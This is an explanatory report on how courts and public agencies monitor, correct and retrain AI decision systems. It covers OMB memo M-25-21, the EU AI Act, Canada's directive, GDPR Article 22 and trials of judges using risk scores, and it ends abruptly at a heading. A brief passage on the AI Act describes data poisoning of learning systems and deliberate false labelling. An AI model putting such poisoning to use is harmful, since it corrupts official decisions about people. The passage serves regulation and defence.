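# Oversight, feedback and retraining of AI decision systems in courts and public agencies

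## What happens to a government decision system after it goes into use

Public agencies and courts use software to help decide who receives a benefit, what a house is worth for tax, who gets a visa and how a tribunal should rule. A decision system is software that makes, recommends, scores or drafts an official decision about a person or organisation. The oldest kind follows rules that programmers wrote by hand. Newer kinds include statistical models that score people based on past cases, and large language models, the type of AI that reads and writes text. Before launch, an agency can test any of these systems on old cases. During deployment, the period of real use that follows, the system handles people and circumstances that were not in the test, so somebody has to check its decisions for errors and change the software.

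In *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the think tank Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses of AI across 41 US federal agencies in 2025, 69% more than a year earlier. Many are back-office tools, but agencies classed 445 as high-impact, meaning that the AI output is the principal basis for an outcome. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the risk-control information that the White House budget office requires.

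### An invented benefits agency

This example uses an invented agency and invented figures. The agency decides 100,000 claims a year for a single benefit. Under the law, 60,000 of the claimants are eligible and 40,000 are not. The agency's decision system refuses 3,000 eligible people (false refusals) and pays 2,000 ineligible ones (wrong payments).

| | System pays | System refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
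| Eligible | 57,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Not eligible | 2,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 41,000 | 100,000 |

Five thousand mistakes in 100,000 claims make an error rate of 5%, but that rate does not distinguish false refusals from wrong payments. Of the 41,000 refused claimants, 3,000 (7.3%) are eligible, while 2,000 of the 59,000 payments (3.4%) go to ineligible people. A system with 4,900 false refusals and 100 wrong payments would also have an error rate of 5%, but claimants would find it much harsher.

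The agency can't fill in this table because it doesn't know the truth about every claim. Instead, it has a file of labels. A label is the recorded "correct answer" for a past case, which developers use to train or test a system. It may come from a caseworker's original decision, an appeal ruling or a fraud investigation, and it can be wrong. If a caseworker misread the income rules three years ago and nobody noticed, the file still lists the resulting decision as the correct answer.

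### From a case to a new version

The system, an official or the two together decide a claim. Later the agency may record an outcome, such as a successful appeal or an investigator's discovery of undeclared income. Staff evaluate the system by comparing its decisions with these records. If they find a fault, someone corrects it and tests the result. The new version then handles the next claims.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe a similar cycle for predictive software. Developers train a model on records of past decisions and outcomes, officials see its predictions and act, their actions affect people's lives, and the results join the records used to build the next model. Accuracy on past records does not guarantee that the later stages will go well. In one of their examples, outside researchers checked a widely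 used hospital model that warns of sepsis and found that it missed 67% of patients who had the condition while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. In another, a large pilot gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a tool that suggested programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely ignored it, so even good suggestions could have little effect.

The cycle also does not close by itself. *Humanwashing* (2026) contrasts decision systems with the control loops of robotics, where engineers drew some of the first diagrams of a human in the loop. In a control loop, a sensor measures the effect of each action, and the measurement alters the next action. After an agency sends a letter refusing a claim, it learns what happened next only if it has built some channel for finding out.

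For *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, Roehl and Crompvoets (2025) interviewed staff, read internal documents and observed work in four Danish policy areas between October 2019 and December 2020. The farm subsidy agency had a comprehensive audit scheme but seldom used the results to improve later decisions. In illness benefits, neither the two municipalities nor their software supplier seemed to have considered the need to keep checking final decisions, and questions from the media and supervisory bodies caught them by surprise. "I think it is difficult to assess the quality," one head of department told the researchers. Quantity was easy to measure because the systems generated case counts and caseloads automatically. The fieldwork is a few years old and covers only Denmark, though Denmark is well ahead of most countries in digital government.

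A system can also become less accurate while its code stays the same, because the cases or the right answers change over time. This is called drift. The Danish illness benefit system relies on salary data from the tax authorities, who mark each type of salary with a technical code. They sometimes adjust the codes without clear warning, and the system then decides claims using missing or faulty salary figures. A change in the law can also make a system less accurate. Suppose parliament raises the income limit, so that 2,000 people whom the invented agency used to refuse correctly are now eligible. If nobody updates the system, it will keep refusing them, which raises false refusals from 3,000 to 5,000 and the error rate from 5% to 7%.

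### What "correcting" means for each kind of system

Correcting one person's decision does not change the software, so an agency can pay a wrongly refused claimant within a week and still refuse the next person in the same position. How the system works largely determines how hard the software is to change and who can change it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts public-sector systems by what each type lets officials, auditors and citizens inspect or control.

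Correcting a system built on hand-written rules means finding the faulty rule and rewriting it. Florida, Texas and California have all run benefit eligibility platforms built this way, and the failures typically came from rules that programmers had coded incorrectly or that distorted the policy. Such faults can be traced in principle, although a system may have thousands of intersecting rules, too many for anyone to keep in mind. A rule can also do harm while working exactly as written, and debugging will not find the problem because it lies in how the policy affects people. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that rejects applicants who have been continuously unemployed for more than six months, which may exclude women who took maternity leave.

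Developers build a learned scoring model by supplying labelled past cases, from which an algorithm works out how much weight to give each fact about a person. The model therefore has no hand-written rule to fix. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for instance, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a fairly simple formula, so auditors can read the weights and see which facts raise a score. They cannot do this with more complex models. Amazon trained a résumé screener on ten years of applications and later scrapped it because it marked down résumés that mentioned women's colleges or sports; engineers could not remove the bias by deleting a single rule. The main way to correct a learned model is to retrain it, which means fitting it again to newer or corrected data. Retraining on bad labels reproduces the same errors.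 An agency can also change the score at which it refuses a claim, but reducing false refusals this way usually increases wrong payments, and vice versa.

Large language models add another difficulty because an outside company has usually trained them on material the agency cannot inspect. The agency can rewrite its instructions to the model, change the documents it supplies, add checks or switch to another product, but it usually cannot repair the model itself. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on such models, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute this to launching the chatbot without enough testing on local law.

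Nevada has been more careful. Its employment department has bought a Google-run tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals, and staff first tried it on old appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and failed to gather information from all the documents in a case. The department's director said both problems had been fixed. The contract requires nine in ten rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's own account, promises a "virtuous cycle" after launch, in which the decisions and feedback of its referees, the officials who hear appeals, refine the AI. Those decisions would in effect be labels. Because referees would make them after reading the AI's draft, a draft that misleads a referee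 may cause the mistake to be fed back to the system as a correct answer.

The organisation that uses a system often cannot change it alone. The organisation that develops or supplies a system is usually called the provider and the one that uses it the deployer, terms that come from European Union law. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed American federal AI uses whose origin Brookings could establish. Fixing a recurring mistake that a caseworker spots in one of these systems may require a contract amendment.

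### Four degrees of withdrawal

Officials can stand closer to or further from the decisions. Four arrangements cover most of the range.

- Officials decide, with advice. In the Danish programme that helps people on long-term sick leave back to work, caseworkers handle every case, and the system compiles data and suggests the next procedural step.
- Officials approve every output. In Nevada the AI drafts the ruling, and nothing takes effect until a referee signs. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense. A referee who departs from the draft makes an override.
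- Officials review only flagged or appealed cases. In Danish illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation, the systems made 70–80% of decisions with no official involved, and passed on cases that were complex or lacked essential data.
- Officials review nothing. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, calls this "human-out-of-the-loop" and includes automated lending decisions in it if no human can override them afterwards.

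The biggest step on this scale is from approving every output to reviewing only exceptions. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare an official who must approve each output to a gate, because no decision goes out without that approval. They compare an official who may step in to a switch, because decisions go out even if the official does nothing. When staff become scarce, a gate creates a visible backlog of unsigned cases, while with a switch the letters still go out on time and nothing shows that checking has lapsed. Baum and Laux also distinguish intervention before a decision takes effect from periodic review afterwards. A weekly review of the logs can lead to retraining and better decisions the next month, but it comes too late to stop the decisions already logged.

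One programme can combine several degrees of human involvement. In May 2026, New Zealand passed a law that widens the use of automated benefit decisions. *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement for Parliament, defines these as decisions without substantial human involvement. At a regular review, the system continues a benefit if the client confirms the details on file and suspends it if the client does not reply in time. Staff take over when a client reports a change, and in certain other cases, such as when someone has declared no changes for three years. A person who never opens the letter can therefore lose a payment before any official has looked at the file. Under the ministry's standard, staff must restore substantial human involvement if they cannot remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias in an automated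 process.

### Why officials step back

Much of the reason is that once software does the drafting, checking is the main labour cost left to cut. In Nevada the tool can produce a ruling in about five minutes, and the referee's check adds another 10 to 30. Without AI the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so the new process may save no time on the simplest appeals. State senator Skip Daly has questioned the promised efficiency on this ground. If the invented agency spent 10 to 30 minutes checking each of its 100,000 claims, it would need between about 16,700 and 50,000 hours a year, or roughly 10 to 31 full-time staff at 1,600 hours each.

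New Zealand's ministry expects automation to reduce the burden on frontline staff and improve accuracy and efficiency. It estimates that the whole package, including an earlier law, will save a net NZ$158 million over five years. The Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) warned that the ministry had lost too many people to monitor its automated decisions properly. The union has jobs to defend, but its worry is reasonable because monitoring requires staff.

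Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 that cuts to staff and contract support had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said, as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, but under certain conditions. He said AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. They should run without a person only where an agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks, and continuously monitors both its networks and its tools.

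Rojas was discussing IT work, not benefit claims, and his conditions are those of a security specialist. They would help catch an agent that opened files it should not have opened, but they would not reveal that an agent with all the proper permissions had refused an eligible claimant, because a false refusal looks the same as a correct one on the network. An agency that applied his argument to benefits would need another way to find its 3,000 false refusals.

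Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event. He favoured keeping humans in the loop, said AI poses a real threat to security, and compared deploying it to handing a child a gun: "you are still responsible for the consequences." His point concerns who bears the blame, which is a different question from the one Rojas raised. An agency can accept full blame and still lack the people to do the checking. Having a reviewer may not be enough either. In FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, the attorney Arthur Sidney argues that a reviewer may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a system, and that someone must have the power to suspend it.

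## Who the rules make responsible for oversight and correction

American federal agencies may suspend the AI systems they use, and sometimes must. These rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that is also known by its number, M-25-21. The European Union splits responsibility between the agency and its supplier, while Canada first settles which decisions software may make alone.

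### Seven practices, and an official who can waive them

OMB's strictest rules apply only to high-impact AI. By 3 April 2026, a year after the memo, agencies had to document seven minimum practices for each high-impact use:

1. Test the system before launch against the results expected in real use. An agency that cannot see the supplier's code or data must test from outside, for example by sending queries and checking the answers.
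2. Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system in use, with tests and periodic human review "where feasible", to pick up changes in the system, its data or its setting.
4. Train and assess the staff who operate it.
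5. Provide human oversight suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. Give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public send feedback, and take it into account.

The third practice should catch drift, but OMB sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of cases to review. The hypothetical benefits agency could review 50 files a year or 5,000 and claim to comply either way.

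Each agency must also have a chief AI officer. The officer keeps the agency's inventory of AI uses, tracks which are high-impact, sets up processes to measure their performance, arranges the independent reviews and oversees compliance. Someone else may accept the risk of a given system. OMB wants that decision made at the "lowest appropriate level", ideally by an official who answers for the programme's results. Such an official will know the benefit well, but will also feel pressure to clear claims quickly.

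The chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably delay critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days, and cannot delegate this responsibility. The agency must publish a summary of its reasons. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer has certified them, though agencies should still apply the practices where they can and let people opt out when possible.

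If a high-impact use does not comply and has no waiver or exemption, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. Agencies also need a plan to take a system out of use when it is "not performing at an appropriate level", and must stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risk. The agency itself judges what level is appropriate.

### The "principal basis" test

All of these duties apply only to high-impact AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that binds people or significantly affects their rights, safety or access to services. OMB also lists purposes it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding who gets or keeps a federal benefit, detecting benefit fraud, assessing foreign nationals who seek entry, and scoring defendants for bail or parole. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must tell the chief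 AI officer in writing. The agency must publish a summary of that judgement, and the chief AI officer can reverse it at any time.

An agency that does not want a use of AI classed as high-impact can argue that the official's judgement is the principal basis for the decision, because the official considers the AI's score or alert along with other material before deciding. This argument has some support from a footnote in the memo, under which AI can form part of a process in a listed category without being high-impact if its output does not actually serve as a principal basis for the decision.

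Yet OMB also wrote that "a high-impact determination is possible whether there is or is not human oversight". The two passages are consistent if high-impact status depends on how much the output contributes to the result, and not simply on whether a person reviews it. OMB's phrase is also "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so an output can qualify alongside an official's own reading of the file. But the memo gives no method for measuring the contribution, and the agency that wants to use the system makes the first judgement.

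Suppose officials at the invented agency must now approve each of the 41,000 refusals that the system recommends, and they approve 40,500. The agency can truthfully say that a person made every decision. But 3,000 of the 41,000 claimants are eligible, and officials overturned only 500 refusals, so at least 2,500 eligible people still lose the benefit. Officials working without the system might have refused some of them anyway. To find out how much the system's output affects officials' decisions, the agency would have to compare these decisions with ones that officials made without seeing it, and the memo does not require that comparison.

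In the 2025 federal inventory, agencies listed 110 AI uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that they had judged not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies gave the "principal basis" test as their reason, and called the definition "extremely narrow". High-impact uses made up 12% of the inventory. In 2024, the two categories that the label replaced, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", made up about 16%. The share may have fallen for other reasons, since NASA alone added more than 400 entries, most of them research projects.

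Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, proposed a test that would be easier to apply, based on whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would also be much harder to evade. But it would cover many tools that only fetch or sort documents, and an agency with limited staff would have to spread its testing and monitoring across all of them.

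### What agencies had done by April 2026

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to do, filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. Its inventory now lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from material.

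Some agencies' inventories did not support their assurances. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in progress and that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements.

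Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with an AI records management system, and the Energy Department did it with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes are defensible, since office assistants and records systems are rarely used to make decisions about members of the public. But reclassification removes all seven duties, while a waiver removes only the ones it names and comes up for renewal every year. That may help explain why FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The one it described excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos from independent review, although the Energy Department had already classified that tool as not high-impact.

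The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither published updated inventories nor replied to the reporters. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that agencies had faced similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration. An agency that misses the deadline must switch off its own AI, so enforcement depends largely on the agency in breach.

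### The dispute over Homeland Security's tools

Homeland Security later updated its inventory and classed several tools as presumed high-impact but not high-impact in fact. Emily Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, criticised these classifications in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (September 2026), arguing that the department is using human review as a loophole. Her main example is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, which scans the border, judges whether a moving object is likely to be a person, and alerts agents. The department did not class the tower as high-impact because, it said, the tower's AI only signals when something it has learned to recognise comes into view.

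Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. She also argues that nobody can review an AI output without being influenced by it. That argument is too broad, because it would make every output that an official reads a principal basis for what the official does next. Her point about the towers is stronger. Agents can check an alert by looking, but nothing prompts them to check a scene for which there was no alert. On any ordinary reading, the alert is a principal basis for sending agents to a place. OMB's memo does not specify whether sending them there already has a "significant effect" on someone's rights or safety, or whether only the later stop or arrest does, for which the agents have their own observations. The same question arises in a benefits office when a fraud score determines which claimants investigators visit.

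Froude also overstates how much the department has left out when she writes that it declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact. In April, FedScoop described Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to identify people from photographs, as one of the department's high-impact uses.

### Europe divides the work between provider and deployer

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists some systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk, and the category also covers many uses in policing, migration and the courts. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system by arguing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The provider must document that assessment before launch and register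 the system, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, so a tool that scores claimants for fraud risk could not qualify, even if an official reviewed every score.

For systems that remain classed as high-risk, the provider must make oversight possible, as Article 14 requires, and the deployer must carry it out. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14* says the design must allow the people in charge to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Giving reviewers these means does not ensure that they catch errors.

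The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. An agency must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system, as a commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains.

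If a caseworker at the invented agency notices that the system keeps refusing claimants who have two part-time jobs, the agency should inform the provider. If the agency has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend the system and notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. If the system no longer meets the act's requirements, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data, so their providers may learn less about errors.

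Repairing a high-risk system can trigger a new conformity assessment. This assessment, first done before launch, checks that the system meets the act's requirements, and providers of benefits software carry it out themselves. Article 43(4) requires a new one after any "substantial modification". Changes to a system that continues to learn in use are exempt if the provider specified them in advance and described them in the technical file. The invented agency's model could therefore be refitted continuously on incoming claims, within stated limits, without a new assessment each time, but adding bank records as a new data source would probably require one.

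If the agency substantially modifies the system itself, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, which is a serious risk for a public body that adapts a purchased model. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), specifies that the original supplier must then provide technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. A supplier that refuses can be fined. The duty does not apply if the supplier had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, so an agency building on a general product needs to check for that restriction before it starts.

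Article 15 deals with two ways in which learning can go wrong. The first is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group and becomes more biased when trained on its own decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The second is data poisoning, in which someone deliberately puts false or slanted examples in the training data. High-risk systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities in this way.

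*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Their wording raises at least two difficulties for public agencies. First, it is unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if the agency retrains the model from time to time and then installs the new version, as most would. Second, a caseworker who enters false labels on purpose is neither unauthorised nor a third party.

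The 2026 amendment also allows deployers, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency could use such data to check whether its false refusals fall mainly on one ethnic group. However, the European Parliament and Council stated that the provision creates no obligation to look for bias.

### When the European duties begin

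These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include benefits, policing and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 43 and 72 lie outside the postponed sections, but they can have little effect before those dates because the rules that class a system as high-risk do not yet apply.

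Article 111 sets separate transition rules for systems already in use. A high-risk system in service before the relevant date comes under the act only if its design later changes significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

A few weeks' difference in launch date can change when a benefits system must comply. If the invented agency launches in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it has until August 2030. If it launches in January 2028, it must comply from the first day. If it launches in November 2027 and replaces the underlying model in 2029, the replacement will probably count as a significant change and make the full duties apply earlier. An agency that knows of a deep fault in an old system therefore has a reason to delay the redesign. Smaller repairs, such as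 correcting one instruction, should not make the duties apply earlier.

The European legislators justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards and of national authorities to enforce the rules. Companies that follow an official "harmonised" standard are legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, while the others were still in development. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers three months to use the guidance before the first deadline.

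### When a person must decide

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making specifies which decisions need a human's approval. The AI Act does this only for biometric identification, and OMB's memo does not do it at all. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for Canada's federal government, introduced the directive in 2019. Before launching a system, a department answers a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four levels. The effects of its decisions are brief and reversible at level I, moderate and probably reversible at level II, hard to reverse at level III, and permanent at level IV.

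Software may make level I and II decisions alone. At levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points and an official must make the final decision. The directive applies both to software that replaces an official's judgement and to software that assists it. A Canadian department therefore assesses the impact first to determine whether a person must be involved, whereas an American agency can cite a person's existing involvement as a reason to treat the impact as low.

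Canada's approach also has weaknesses. The department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and an official who makes the final decision may still approve whatever the software recommends. Outsiders also learn little about how officials and software work together. In November 2025 the government published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry for *Bureaucratic Silences* and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and that entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise failures. Many entries for systems that classify or summarise documents did not mention the possibility of error. The study covers only what departments wrote down, so some may supervise their systems better than the register suggests.

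In the European Union, an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22, which sets out this right, makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and, most important for public agencies, decisions that EU or national law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain "suitable" safeguards, but Article 22 lets the legislature decide what form they take.

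The word "solely" seems to allow the same argument as "principal basis", since an agency could add an official and the article would no longer apply. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and a bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had decided. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the scoring company would not count as making the decision and the bank could not explain the score.

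The judgment concerned contracts with a private lender. If courts apply the same reasoning to a benefits agency, a fraud score that caseworkers almost always follow would count as the decision, no matter who signs the letter. The test depends on how the recipient uses the score in practice, so records of how often officials depart from the score could serve as evidence. Courts have not yet settled how heavily the recipient must rely on the score.

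### Who detects, decides, repairs and pays

The table sets out the main duties under the four regimes. The AI Act column shows the position once the high-risk rules apply.

| | US memo M-25-21 | EU AI Act | Canada's directive | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect errors | The agency monitors, with human review where feasible | The deployer monitors and reports; the provider collects and analyses data | The department monitors outcomes on a schedule | The affected person contests the decision |
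| Decide the case | The agency chooses how; people get human review when appropriate | The deployer's overseer can override the output | Software may decide at levels I and II; an official decides at III and IV | A person, unless an exception applies |
| Repair the system | The agency fixes it or stops using it | The provider corrects it; the deployer suspends it if it poses a risk | The department | No duty under this article |
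| Pay | No fines and no new rights for the public | Fines for providers and deployers; each country decides how far they apply to public bodies | No compensation scheme | Compensation for unlawful processing, under a separate article |

Some systems fall outside these rules. OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and the AI Act's definition largely does too. That exclusion would apply to eligibility platforms like those in Florida, Texas and California. OMB's memo also binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover these state platforms or Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals. Canada's directive does include rule-based software, and Article 22 applies to any kind of automated processing of personal data.

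The rules also leave a gap between correcting a case and correcting the system. If a claimant with two part-time jobs wins an appeal, none of the four regimes expressly requires the agency to find everyone else the system refused for the same reason. None of them sets a maximum rate of false refusals either. The invented agency could have a signed impact assessment, trained staff and a working appeals office and still refuse 3,000 eligible people a year.

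The agency also has little financial reason to look for them. If the benefit is worth 500 a month and the errors go unnoticed for six months, the agency has kept 9 million that it owed to those 3,000 people. It may have to pay arrears to those who appeal. For the others, finding the errors depends on the agency monitoring its own decisions, even though it keeps the money if it finds nothing.

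## Officials reviewing individual decisions

Suppose the invented benefits agency has an official approve each of its 41,000 refusals before the letter goes out. At two minutes each, the work takes about 1,370 hours a year, which is less than one full-time post. If the official notices a fifth of the 3,000 false refusals, 600 eligible people get their benefit and 2,400 still don't. The official will also overturn some of the 38,000 correct refusals. Overturning 1% of them creates 380 wrong payments, and overturning 2% creates 760, which is more than the 600 errors the review removed.

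The agency can't judge this work by how often the official disagrees with the system. Review is useful only if officials can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the override rate doesn't measure this. In the 1% case, the official overrides 980 decisions, or 2.4% of the files. Overturning the decisions in 980 randomly chosen files would produce the same override rate but help only about 72 eligible people.

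### Green's two arguments

Many governments have assumed that officials can effectively review individual algorithmic decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasize the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green first argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because most research finds that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They reject good advice, accept bad advice, and often make decisions worse when they override the algorithm.

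Green's second argument is that these policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and by shifting blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the software blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks shifting blame this way would be a problem even if reviewers were reliable.

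The first argument combines two opposite failings, automation bias and algorithm aversion. An official with automation bias may act on a wrong output despite evidence against it, or may overlook a problem because the system raised no alert. The second mistake is likely at the invented agency, because its official sees only refusals and never looks at the 2,000 wrong payments. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to dismiss a system's advice even when it is good, often after seeing the system make a mistake.

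De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) noted in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that studies of automation bias mostly concern diagnosis, while studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern forecasts of what people will do. In diagnosis, a person could in principle find the right answer now, such as which part of an aircraft has failed. Deciding a benefit claim is closer to diagnosis, since the claimant's income and household are present facts, while bail depends on a forecast. The best-designed trials involve bail, so their results only partly apply to benefits.

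### Trials with judges

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compared bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, made with and without the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal record to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or for release on a signed promise to return. Court staff gave the judge the scores and recommendation only when the case number was even, so assignment was close to random.

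The early data covered 1,891 people. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a slightly updated version in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 24.5% when the judge had. The printout therefore changed some decisions but did not make them significantly more accurate.

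Accuracy was hard to measure because nobody can observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose that in each half of the trial, 700 people would have stayed out of trouble if released on a promise. If the judge released 600 of them this way without the printout and 620 with it, 20 fewer people got needless bail with the printout. The difference would still be 20 if the total in each half were 750, so the researchers could estimate the change without knowing the total.

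The judge was right to be wary of the score, because relying on it alone would have led to significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made. The score also tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have behaved without it. A large language model deciding alone did worse than the judge too. These results are interim and come from one county, but they are evidence against the idea that overriding an algorithm usually makes a decision worse.

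In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges worked from files without a hearing, much as a benefits official would. The judges were harsher than the score. When it recommended release without cash bail, judges who could not see the recommendation set cash bail about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for judges who could see it.

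Whether that drop was an improvement depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. The more harm one assumes, the better the decisions made with the score look. The score cannot be used to resolve this, because it predicts what a defendant will do if released and does not estimate whether bail would change that. Bail prevents some defendants from committing a crime, makes no difference to others, and may make a few more likely to offend.

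Judges may also have aims that the score leaves out. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to risk scores in sentencing but systematically departed from the associated recommendations, which suggests they were pursuing other goals. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Stevenson and Doleac reported in an earlier version of the study that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

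Officials can also treat groups unequally when they override scores. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, the gap in detention between Black and white defendants widened. The economist Alex Albright, whose work De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, found that this was partly because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black. An agency that treats overrides as a sign of healthy independence should check which groups benefit from them.

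### Child-welfare screeners shown the wrong scores

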